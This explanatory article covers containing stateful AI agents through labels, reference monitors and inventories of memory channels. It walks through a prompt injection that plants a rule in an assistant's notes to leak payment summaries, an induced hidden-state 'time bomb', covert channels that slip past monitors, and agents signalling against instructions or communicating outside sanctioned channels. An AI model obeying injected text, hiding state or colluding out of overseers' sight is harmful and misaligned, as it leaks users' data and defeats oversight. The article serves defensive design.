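# Containing stateful AI agents through explicit, tracked state

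## What an agent's state is and how it can be tracked

A stateful AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as sending a message or editing a file, and carries information from one step to the next. Its state is everything from earlier steps that can change what it does next. This includes the conversation transcript, notes from last week, saved files and, in some systems, altered model weights. Containing an agent means keeping its actions within the limits its operator has set. State makes this harder because a document the agent read a month ago may cause an action today. In one approach, which draws on computer security research from the 1970s, the builder puts the agent's changeable memory in stores that people can read, records where each item came from, and has a program check those records before the agent acts.

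Many agents keep no state between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this design episodic, because the agent receives a task, calls its tools, answers and resets. A designer can consider each task separately and can expect the agent to behave well if the prompt is clean and the operator has authorised the tool calls. This no longer holds when the agent keeps anything that can influence or authorise a later action. Agents now keep many such things, including user preferences, open commitments, access tokens, permissions and lessons from past tasks. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such systems and found much more research on storing and retrieving state than on correcting or revoking it.

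### How a text function becomes an agent

In ordinary use, a language model takes in text and produces text, and nothing inside the model changes in the process. A second call contains no information from the first unless the harness adds it to the input. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. In a plain chat, the harness keeps the transcript and resends all of it at every turn.

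In an agent, the model's output is either a reply or a structured request to call a named tool with certain arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the transcript and calls the model again.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, wrote this loop down precisely, as the basis for a Microsoft system named FIDES. They separate the loop from a planner *P*, a piece of code that takes its own state σ and the latest message *m* and returns a new state and an action. Tools read and write a separate datastore *d*, which stands for mailboxes, files and everything else the agent can touch. With *M* for the model and *f* for a tool, the loop runs as follows:

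```
loop(σ, d, m):
    σ', action = P(σ, m)
    Query(h, T):    m' = M(h, T)         then loop(σ', d, m')
    Call(f, args):  d', r = f(d, args)   then loop(σ', d', r)
    Finish(r):      return r
```

A query gives the model a message history *h* and a list of available tools *T*. A tool call changes the datastore and produces a result, which becomes the next message. In the simplest planner, the state σ is just the conversation so far. The planner appends each new message and queries the model after every user message or tool result. It passes on any tool call the model requests and stops when the model produces a plain reply.

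The model appears in the loop as *M(h, T)*, with no memory of its own among its inputs or outputs. The loop therefore assumes that the model keeps nothing between calls and that all state is in σ or *d*. An inventory of the agent's memory is possible only under this assumption. Real systems can break it, for instance by updating the model's weights as it works. A model can also carry implicit memory in the wording of its outputs. The equations still hold in that case, but a human reader may not notice the memory.

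### An office assistant with notes

For example, an office assistant might work for one employee, Maya. It can read her mail, add to a file of notes, and send messages to colleagues or to outside addresses. The conversation ends with each session, but the notes file remains, and the harness reads it into the new conversation at the start of the next session. In terms of the loop, σ starts afresh each session, while the mailbox and the notes persist in *d*.

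On Monday, Maya asks her AI assistant to summarize her email about a supplier. In one message, a stranger writes that finance now wants a copy of every payment summary sent to a certain address. The assistant saves this in its notes as a standing rule. On Thursday, Maya asks it to send a payment summary to her manager, and the assistant also sends it to the stranger.

The stranger's sentence is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data the agent reads in order to redirect it. It works because instructions and data both reach the model as text, with no reliable boundary between them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, paired with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Program code scores each case by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the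 benchmark's original fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place, so that attack is now a weak test of strong models.

Memory allows the attack to begin on Monday and take effect on Thursday. Ding and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which poisoned memory from one ordinary interaction takes effect long after the attacker has gone. A filter on Thursday's incoming mail would find nothing wrong. Neither would a monitor that checks only Thursday's action, because the assistant is sending a payment summary to two addresses that its own notes support.

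### Explicit state and tracked state

The notes file is explicit state because it sits in a store outside the model, where a person or a program can list and read it. A reviewer who opens it on Thursday evening will find the rule about finance, but not whether Maya or a stranger dictated it. To find that out, she needs the state to be tracked, which means that the harness records every read and write along with its origin. The record for this note would show when and in which session it was written, and would list the stranger's mail among the texts in the conversation when the model produced it.

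These two properties help a monitor in different ways. Because the notes are explicit, whatever differed between Thursday and any other day was in the text of Thursday's calls, provided the model itself has not changed. The harness can keep that text, which gives the reviewer a full list of possible causes. Tracking shortens the list and lets the reviewer trace the problem to the mail that started it, before Thursday.

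Explicit and tracked state also differ in how they support bounding, which means limiting what can influence an action in the first place. When state is explicit, the harness that assembles the model's input can leave out a note, and a note that never enters the input cannot influence the call. However, someone has to judge whether to include each note. When state is also tracked, so that each note's origin is recorded, a general rule can replace those judgments, for example that no text from outside senders may influence the choice of a recipient.

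A system can easily have the first property without the second. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, points out that FIDES keeps its labels, which mark origin and secrecy, for only one planner run. If Maya's assistant relied only on FIDES, its notes would still be readable on Thursday, but the record of their origins would be gone.

Ding and colleagues want operators to be able to establish what information an agent had, when it had it and why it acted. Tracking cannot establish why the agent acted, because a record of origins shows which texts could have influenced an action but not which sentence was decisive.

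### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of controlling a program through its memory is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. His list of possible leaks starts with memory. A program that has memory can collect data and hand it over when the owner calls the program. The list also includes files, messages, and stranger routes, such as encoding a few bits in the bill for using the program or in the load it puts on the machine.

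From this, Lampson concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing within itself from one call to the next. He thought this rule was easy to enforce in most systems of his day, and a single model call satisfies it automatically. The harness breaks the rule by design when it feeds stored text back in, because Maya wants an assistant that remembers. Erasing everything after each task would restore the rule but make the assistant less useful.

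Lampson treated storage outside the program separately. He held that fairly simple techniques would keep a program from misusing it, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage the system offers. Agents pose the same difficulty. Lampson wrote about a customer who fears that data will get out, but he did not consider the data coming in, such as the stranger's text that started Maya's trouble.

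### Labels, and how they combine

Both directions fit into one scheme, which Denning described in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. It lets information move while controlling where it ends up. Every object, such as a file or a variable, belongs to a security class. A flow relation defines which classes may pass information to which others, and a combining operation gives the class of anything a program computes from several sources. A value derived from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ may go into an object *b* only if their combined class may flow to the class of *b*. In the later *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning name Lampson's confinement problem as an important application of this model.

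Denning's lattice structure follows from how information flows. If information may go from class *A* to class *B* and from *B* to *C*, a program can move it from *A* to *C* in two steps, so banning the direct move would be pointless. The relation therefore has to be an ordering. A combination of information must have the lowest class that is at least as high as the class of each part, which is called the least upper bound, or join. A finite set of classes with such an ordering, a lowest class and a join for every pair forms a lattice.

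Agent builders attach the classes to data as labels, which record who may read an item or how far its source is trusted. Costa and colleagues write *x* ⊑ *y* when label *x* lies at or below label *y*, and *x* ⊔ *y* for the join of the two. Data may flow only upward in the ordering.

| What the label records | Lower | Higher | Label on data from both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
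| Confidentiality | public | secret | secret |
| Permitted readers | more people | fewer people | only the people on both lists |

The last row is the most useful in an office. Suppose that Maya, her manager and Priya may read one mail thread, and that Maya, Priya and Tom may read another. Only Maya and Priya may then read a summary of both, so the assistant may not send it to the manager, even though the manager may read the first thread. An item can carry both an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and a policy can test either. Papers differ on whether the most trusted data goes at the top or the bottom of the integrity ordering. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across requests, puts it at the top and takes the lower of two labels when it combines them. Under either convention, the combined data gets the less trusted label.

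### Taint tracking

Taint tracking passes labels from inputs to everything a program derives from them. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is the join of theirs. This can be quite exact for ordinary code, but not for a model call, because nobody can tell which input words affected the output. The cautious default is to give the output the join of the labels on everything in the input. Monday's note would be labeled untrusted because the stranger's mail was in the conversation when the model wrote it.

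Denning distinguished objects with a fixed class from objects whose class changes with their contents, and the notes file could be either. If its label is fixed at trusted, the harness has to refuse Monday's note, but if the label can change, the harness accepts the note and the file becomes untrusted from then on. A single label for the whole file would make every note Maya ever dictated untrusted because of the stranger's sentence, whereas a label on each note would limit the effect to one. *ActPlane* (2026) works at a coarser level still, labeling processes, files and network connections in the operating system around the harness. It only adds labels and never removes them, so it can check a rule about the past from an object's current labels without searching the log. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that carry labels from the elements of a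 web page to the browser's clicks and keystrokes, or through a graph that links messages, tasks and the states of agents.

Labels miss one kind of flow, which Denning named an implicit flow. Her example is "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0". If *b* starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at it afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Costa and colleagues do not claim to stop such flows, so an observer who can watch the sequence of an agent's tool calls may still infer a little about the secrets behind it. They judged a guarantee against implicit flows unusable because it would in effect forbid the agent to write anything in public after reading anything secret.

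### The reference monitor

Labels don't stop attacks unless the system enforces policies based on them. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES blocked every injection attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. Without policy checks, every planner they compared, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.

A reference monitor does the blocking. It checks every action against a policy, and the agent cannot bypass it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the idea and sets three conditions. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with these conditions. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check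 whenever the operating system ran on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse and test completely. A second language model that reads an agent's transcripts may well catch misbehaviour, but it falls further short of the third condition than GCOS did.

The natural place for an agent's monitor is the "Call" line of the loop, because the model can only request a tool and the harness has to run it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a call only if the label on the decision to call the tool and the label on each argument are at or below the level set by the tool's policy. For example, the policy for Maya's message tool might require a trusted choice of recipients. On Thursday the untrusted note is in the conversation,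 so the model's choice of recipients is untrusted too. The call fails this check, so the harness stops the message or asks Maya.

It also stops the manager's copy, because one model call produced both addresses from the same input and their labels are identical. This is over-tainting, the spread of labels until they block harmless actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how every item eventually carries every label, which makes tracking them useless. The usual remedy is declassification, a deliberate and limited relaxation of a label, as when Maya looks at a note and confirms that it is hers. For integrity labels, the literature prefers the term "endorsement".

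The test also relies on an assumption in both Microsoft papers that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted and that attacks come through the data. A model's output takes its label from its input, so if the model does something unwanted on clean input, the action is labeled trusted and passes the integrity check. The check on permitted readers still keeps the payment summary from anyone outside the list, whatever led the model to send it.

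## Finding every channel that carries state

A monitor can act on an item's label only if the harness recorded where the item came from. The builder therefore needs a list of every channel through which the agent's past can affect its later behavior. The list includes kinds of storage that Lampson didn't have to consider, including storage that belongs to the company running the model and documents held by other people.

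The loop shows where to look. As long as the model stays the same, whatever influences a call has to arrive in the message history *h* or the tool list *T*. Whatever the agent leaves behind goes into its own state σ or the datastore *d*. A builder can work from both ends:

1. Save the complete text of some real model calls and trace each part to the place that supplied it. Parts that never change, such as a fixed system prompt, can come off the list.
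2. For each tool, write down everything it can change, including side effects such as log files. Then ask whether any later call, by this agent or another, could take in the result.
3. Search the documentation of the model provider and of every outside service for data that they keep between calls.
4. For each place, record who can write to it, how long its contents last, and whether reads and writes pass through the harness.

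Saved calls show only the channels that were active at the time, so the rest have to come from the list of tool effects. The result resembles a shared-resource matrix, a table that security engineers use to find leaks in operating systems. Any resource that one party can change and another can observe is a possible channel, regardless of its intended purpose.

### Stores that the harness manages

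The conversation history is the easiest channel to list, because the harness assembles it. Anyone whose text a tool returns can write to it.

Long conversations outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, so many systems replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A person can read the summary if the harness asks a model to write it in plain text. The compaction built into OpenAI's interface instead returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI also tells developers to treat its version as opaque. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction saves the tool's description inside the encrypted item, and the model can call the tool on a later turn. A harness that keeps the original transcript has a record of the text that went into the item, but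 not of what the item retained.

Memory files can be much more visible to the developer. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a design where the model requests file operations and the developer's application runs them, so every read and write passes through code the developer controls. The files last until someone deletes them. The application has to check each requested path, because otherwise a request could reach files outside the memory directory.

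A vector store holds pieces of text that the harness can search by similarity of meaning. In the agents that *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines, the store accumulates text across sessions, and the latest tool result serves as the search key. Whoever wrote that result can therefore affect which old records enter the next call. A stranger's mail about payments could bring up Maya's old notes about payments. The builder should record who can influence what the store returns as well as who can add text to it.

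### Stores in tools and at the provider

The harness can record less of what happens in the datastores behind its tools. It can log its own calls to a mailbox, but not the mail that strangers send or the messages Maya deletes on her phone. It also misses some of what happens in working directories. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, lists open files, temporary variables, partial plans and checkpoints among the things that agents keep outside the model so that they can resume a task. When an agent runs code, that code opens files by itself, and only the command and its output pass through the harness. Tracing at the operating-system boundary can record this file access.

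Some state never reaches the developer's machines. A developer can give OpenAI's text interface the identifier of a stored response or conversation, and the harness then sends only the new message while OpenAI supplies the earlier ones. Stored responses last 30 days by default, and conversations have no such limit. Developers can turn off the storage of responses. Even when the harness manages the history itself, it has to send back the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form.

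The provider may keep several other stores. Under OpenAI's retention rules, vector stores last until someone deletes them, as do files with no expiry date. A hosted container for running code loses its data when it expires, and third-party tool servers have their own policies. Zero Data Retention, a setting for approved customers, doesn't cover conversations, files or vector stores.

OpenAI may also cache the model's intermediate calculations on a prompt for up to 24 hours. People cannot read these stored activations, but the model computes them from text that the harness sends again anyway. Caching them should speed up the answer without changing it.

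Other agents are channels too, with state of their own. Suppose that Maya's employer has added a search index of her past sessions, a folder where her assistant can run code, and a second assistant for her colleague Priya. The inventory might then look like this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Do reads and writes pass through the harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Maya, the model, anyone whose text a tool returns | One session | Yes |
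| Summary of the history | A model, working from the whole history | One session | Yes, but nobody can read it if the provider encrypts it |
| Notes file | Maya and the model, which may be following a stranger's text | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if every access uses the memory tool |
| Search index | The harness, from the text of past sessions | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if the harness logs the results of each search |
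| Mailbox | Anyone who writes to Maya, Maya, the assistant | As long as the employer keeps mail | Only the assistant's own calls |
| Working folder | Code that the assistant runs, other programs | Until someone clears it | Only commands and their output |
| Prompt cache | The provider | Up to 24 hours | No |
| Provider-side session | The provider, from each request and reply | 30 days, or until someone deletes the conversation | Only the new message and an identifier |
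| Priya's assistant | Priya, its model, anyone who writes to her | As long as its own stores | Only messages to and from Maya's assistant |
| Documents the assistant wrote | The model, then anyone who edits a copy | As long as any copy exists | Yes, but nothing links the later read to the earlier write |

### Covert channels

Lampson's list of leaks included routes that nobody built to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine. These are covert channels, and they can run through any row of the table. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) distinguishes data hidden in the content of a legitimate message from data that leaks through the message's timing, size or order, which he calls a side channel. A list of permitted destinations stops neither, because the message goes somewhere permitted, and a scan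 for known secrets finds nothing to match.

No builder can close all such routes because, as Metere notes, an agent that may choose whether to send a message can always convey one bit by its choice. He therefore tries to measure and reduce how much a channel can carry. In his tests, an encoder hides known bits *S* in a message, the defence processes the message, and a decoder tries to recover the bits, producing *R*. The remaining capacity is the mutual information *I(S; R)*. For random bits, this is one bit per hidden bit if recovery is perfect, and zero if the decoder does no better than chance.

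Metere reports zero capacity on every channel he tested except one image channel, whose capacity he could only limit. He built both the defence and the fifteen encoders he tested it against, so the result may not hold for an encoding he did not think of.

### Implicit memory

Metere is concerned with data that leaves the system, but hidden data can also come back. *Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) defines implicit memory as a model's ability to carry state between otherwise independent interactions without a memory store provided by the system. The model hides information in its output and recovers it when that output returns as input. For example, Maya's assistant might draft a letter on Monday, and on Thursday she might paste it into a new session to have it shortened. If the draft contains hidden information about Monday's session, the new session receives that information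 even though the harness never passed it on as memory.

Such memory requires the model's outputs to eventually return to it as inputs. They can return through a different user, or even reach a different model. Salem and colleagues give many ordinary examples, such as code that a model writes and later edits, or mail that it drafts and later summarises. They concede that it is hard to say how common this is overall. They cite one audit that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages, but that figure doesn't show how often a model gets its own text back. An office assistant constantly gets its own text back, because replies quote the mail it sent.

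Implicit memory is append-only, meaning that a model can reliably add information to it but cannot reliably remove any. Suppose that one version of Maya's letter carries the hidden bits 100 and a later version carries 110. If the model next receives a copy with 100, it cannot tell whether someone cleared the second bit or whether the copy is simply the older one. A missing bit therefore conveys nothing. The workable rule is to keep every bit that arrives and add new ones:

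```
s' = s OR x
```

Here *s* is the state recovered from the input, *x* holds the bits that the current input adds, and *s'* is the state written into the output. The state can only increase, as labels do under Denning's join. A counter built this way gives a lower bound, because the model may have received an old copy. If a defender strips the hidden bits from one copy, that resets the state in everything derived from it, but other copies keep their hidden bits.

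### What the demonstrations measured

Salem and colleagues distinguish induced implicit memory, which someone creates on purpose through prompts or training, from organic implicit memory, which would emerge without that step. All their demonstrations use the induced kind. The main one is a "time bomb", a hidden behaviour that starts only after several conditions have appeared across separate interactions. They chose eight signs that a business is in financial trouble, such as a tax lien or missed wages, and assigned one hidden bit to each. The model was meant to recommend a fictional cryptocurrency when all eight bits were on.

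In one version, the instructions were in the system prompt, which a company building on someone else's model can usually write. The researchers tested this version on 999 inputs. A third carried no earlier state, a third carried a random one, and a third had all eight bits on. In the other version, they fine-tuned six small open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on examples held back from training. The table gives the range across models.

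| Version | All eight bits right, no earlier state | All eight bits right, earlier state present | Behaviour started when it should | Behaviour started when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without reasoning | 12.9–26.4% | 26.7–31.2% | 75.4–100% | 13.2–29.4% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 56.2–65.8% | 52.3–81.1% | 79.0–99.7% | 0–2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 77.8–82.4% | 88.6–90.8% | 90.1–98.4% | 1.3–1.9% |

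Models that reason before answering did far better than those that don't. Fine-tuning made even the smallest model more accurate at tracking the bits than any prompted model. On ordinary tasks, the fine-tuned models differed by less than 1% from clean versions in average loss and perplexity, two standard measures of how well a model predicts text, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the change.

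Each test covered a single step, with the earlier state already in the input. Errors would build up over a chain of documents. If the best prompted result, 81.1%, held independently at every step, five steps in a row would be free of errors only about 35% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best fine-tuned model. A missed sign might turn up again later, so an error would not necessarily ruin the attack. The results show that models can perform each operation the time bomb needs, but not that a time bomb would survive months of office editing.

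Salem and colleagues write of the organic form, "We do not claim this occurs in today's models", but they consider it plausible in future because carrying a little state forward could help a model stay consistent across revisions. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of agents with fixed weights learned through repeated contact to pass on a confidential finding. They did this against instructions, without being given a code, and under a monitor that read every message. These agents were signalling to partners rather than leaving information for themselves, but the result weakens the assumption that hidden signals require someone to design the code.

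### Cleaning text and cutting the return path

Normalising text means converting it to a standard form and deleting characters that readers cannot see. It takes little compute, and it completely removed the hidden state in the time-bomb tests, which relied on such characters. Metere treats this as lossless and applies it from the first day. Salem and colleagues are more cautious, because deleting every invisible character can break legitimate formatting. Persian, for instance, uses one in ordinary spelling. Normalising also does not remove information hidden in a text's meaning or organisation.

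Paraphrasing by a language model removes more, because it replaces the original wording. It also erased the invisible characters in the time-bomb tests. Salem and colleagues then tried an encoding based on the content and structure of the answer. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 texts with given hidden bits; 98% carried the bits correctly, and 95% still did after paraphrasing. But an encoding that survives this well is hard for a model to use. Under conditions like those of the prompted time bomb, GPT-5.2 got the whole encoding right in only 18% of cases. Fine-tuning might raise that figure, but the researchers did not test it.

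Paraphrasing can damage any text whose exact wording matters, such as code, contracts and quotations. It adds a model call for every text, and that model also has to read untrusted input. Metere gives his paraphrasing model a fixed prompt that marks the input as data, but if the model is unavailable, the text goes through unparaphrased.

Cutting the return path works against any encoding, because a model cannot recover information from output it never receives. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, provide some evidence of how this would affect answers in ordinary chat. They gave four models shortened histories of real conversations and had GPT-5 compare the answers with those based on the full history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the answers, and keeping only the last exchange was often good enough. Removing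 all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while removing the whole history lowered it substantially.

The two versions that did best leave the return path open. A summary is still the model's own text, and a model that sees only the last exchange can copy hidden state from each reply into the next. Closing the path within a chat means removing the model's replies altogether, which modestly reduces quality, though it sometimes helps. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked to switch to a different plotting method carried over a setting from its earlier code and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier answer was left out.

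An agent would probably lose more than a chatbot if its past outputs were withheld, because they include its tool calls. Without them, Maya's assistant might send the same payment summary twice, and it could not read a reply that quotes its own mail. A harness that records which documents the agent wrote can limit the damage by cleaning or withholding only those. Taint tracking also helps, because a label applies to the whole document even if nobody can find the hidden part. But the label disappears when Priya copies the text into a new mail.

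### Testing whether the list is complete

A design that keeps agents apart is weak evidence that no channel connects them. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the outside evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The builder therefore has to test the list of channels against the running system.

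The simplest test is to account for every part of the model's input. The harness saves each request, and a program matches each passage to a row of the inventory. A passage with no match points to a channel missing from the inventory. The saved request may not contain the whole input, though. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. A session identifier also stands for text that the request doesn't contain. The test is most reliable when the harness sends the full history itself and the builder has switched off storage at the provider.

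The builder can also plant a different harmless phrase in each place the agent can write to, let the agent work for several days, and search all later inputs for the phrases. A phrase that arrives by a route not on the list reveals a missing channel. The search misses any phrase that a model has reworded on the way.

A reset test can reveal a hidden channel even if the builder can't recognise the text it carries. Two copies of the assistant process Monday's mail, but only one receives the stranger's message. The builder then restores every listed channel to the same contents in both copies and gives both the same task on Thursday. If they behave differently, a channel outside the list has carried information over from Monday. Because model outputs vary at random, the builder has to repeat the task and compare how often each action occurs. If a hidden channel triggered an otherwise unseen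 action in 5% of runs, 60 runs would have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The builder should also do a trial run with one known channel, such as the notes file, left unrestored. If the test can't detect that difference, a clean result is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

To test for implicit memory, Salem and colleagues suggest replacing the model's returned text with text from another model and measuring whether behaviour changes. The builder could have a different model write Maya's letter with the same content and compare what the assistant does with each version. A difference may come from style alone, so it only justifies a closer look. Finding no difference is also weak evidence, because the time bomb does nothing unusual until all eight conditions have appeared. Salem and colleagues think that tests before deployment probably cannot reach that state, and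 they recommend repeating them while the system is in use. The reset test also needs repeating whenever someone adds a tool or changes a provider setting, since either can open a new channel.

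## Keeping memory in a form that can be read

A complete list of channels shows where an agent stores information about its past, but a reviewer may still be unable to read that information. An agent can keep memory as text, as stored activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes from its input), or as changes to the model's weights. Text is explicit state, while activations and weights are opaque state because people cannot read them directly.

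### Text, activations and weights

Suppose Maya likes summaries with the figures first. Her assistant could keep this as one line in its notes file, which Maya can correct or delete. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes this form of memory as separate units that a program can access and change one at a time. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed memory design, points out that a developer puzzled by an answer can also check which lines the harness retrieved for it.

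The harness could instead store activations from Maya's past conversations and load them into the model later. Or her employer could train the model on those conversations, so that it tends to put figures first without needing a note. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), another survey, describes both forms as compact but generally harder to inspect, edit, trace to a particular observation or move to a different model. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), which proposes a memory system for chat agents, adds that weight updates take a lot of resources to revise and can damage what the model learned before.

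| | Text | Stored activations | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person or a monitoring model read it? | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |
| Can a program compare two versions? | Yes, line by line | Only as numbers | Only as numbers, or by testing how the model behaves |
| Can a filter check what the agent retained? | Yes | No, only the text it came from | No, only the training examples |
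| Can the builder remove one item? | Yes, by deleting it | Only if it has a block of its own | Usually only by going back to earlier weights, which also loses later learning |

A vector store mixes two of these forms. Its text stays readable, but the search compares vectors, so a reviewer can more easily see which notes the search returned than why it returned them. When a system compresses a known document into stored activations, a reviewer can read the document but can't confirm what the compressed copy kept.

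Filtering matters most for an attack like Monday's. The stranger's mail may pass for ordinary business, but a standing rule in the notes file to copy payment summaries to an outside address looks suspicious. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 forum sequence, makes the general point that a filter on text memory can check what the agent retained as well as what it saw.

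Text is also the simplest form of memory to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that if a system looks up a harmful document, the operator can delete the document. Some systems make removal harder by combining forms of memory. MemVerse, one of the systems in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, periodically trains a separate memory model on selected items from a text store. Deleting a note from the store would leave its effect in that model's weights. To remove the effect, the builder would need to have saved the earlier weights and repeat the training without the note.

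Most builders can still avoid storing memory in a form that can't be read. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already widely used, but weight changes after deployment as a subject of research.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Readable memory would be less useful if a model could work out a long plan internally and write down only the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that current models cannot do this when the plan needs enough steps.

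Their argument rests on how the Transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can also draw on what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only when the model writes a token and takes it in again at the bottom of the stack. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the stack can perform therefore has to pass through the written text, called the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues compare it to working memory, which stores intermediate results for further reasoning.

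They call the combination of this claim and legibility the externalized reasoning property. It means that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default. The architecture supports only the claim about working memory. Legibility depends on training, because models that learn from human writing tend to use words as people do. A model could in principle use words with different meanings, and training that rewards only correct answers may encourage this.

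In tests, monitors have caught models explaining their misbehaviour, for example with "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Maya's employer could learn what had gone wrong from a sentence like that in Thursday's chain of thought. However, the model might write it out of habit rather than because the task requires it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much such monitoring's success depends on habit, which further training could change. Sending a message to one extra address takes very little reasoning, so the working-memory argument gives no assurance that the assistant would mention the rule.

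### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure of how much reasoning fits between two readable tokens. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through anything people can read.

The three Google DeepMind researchers break the network into a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that can run in parallel don't add to the depth, so it counts only steps that must happen in sequence. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what makes up a layer.

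For a network *f* with *S* parameters, the definition is:

```
Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C),
           where C computes f and its size is polynomial in S

opaque serial depth = max over readable nodes u of Depth(f_u)
```

The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the right output for every input. The readable nodes are usually the tokens, and *f_u* is the function that computes node *u* from the nearest readable nodes before it.

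Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The main rule for counting is that adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. For a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, the count goes as follows:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
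2. The second hidden layer multiplies (1 step), adds four products (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
3. The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The bound is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program to automate it. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound by hand | By hand, at the longest text the model accepts | By program, at the same length |
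|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The program misses some shortcuts, so its bounds are about 28% higher, but it runs in seconds. All these figures are upper limits on what a model could do, so they don't show that it performs thousands of useful reasoning steps per token.

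The model's design matters much more than the length of the text. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the number of values in each activation vector.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | Every token is readable |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | An unreadable state passes from token to token |
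| Transformer that reasons in vectors for *N* steps | *L N* (log *T* + log *D*) | Each step feeds an unreadable vector back to the bottom of the stack |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft repeatedly | The depth of one revision | Every draft is readable, if people can make sense of it |
| Any of these with a lasting opaque memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | The model can keep building on what it stored |

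The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. That is well below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. The two models also differ in their number of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

### What an opaque memory does to the bound

The last row of the table is the relevant one for agents with memory. If a model reads stored activations, processes them and writes the result back without producing tokens, each stored item can contain more hidden reasoning than the one before. Counting every model call or every write would still give an upper limit on the depth of this reasoning, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that limit would be too high to offer any assurance.

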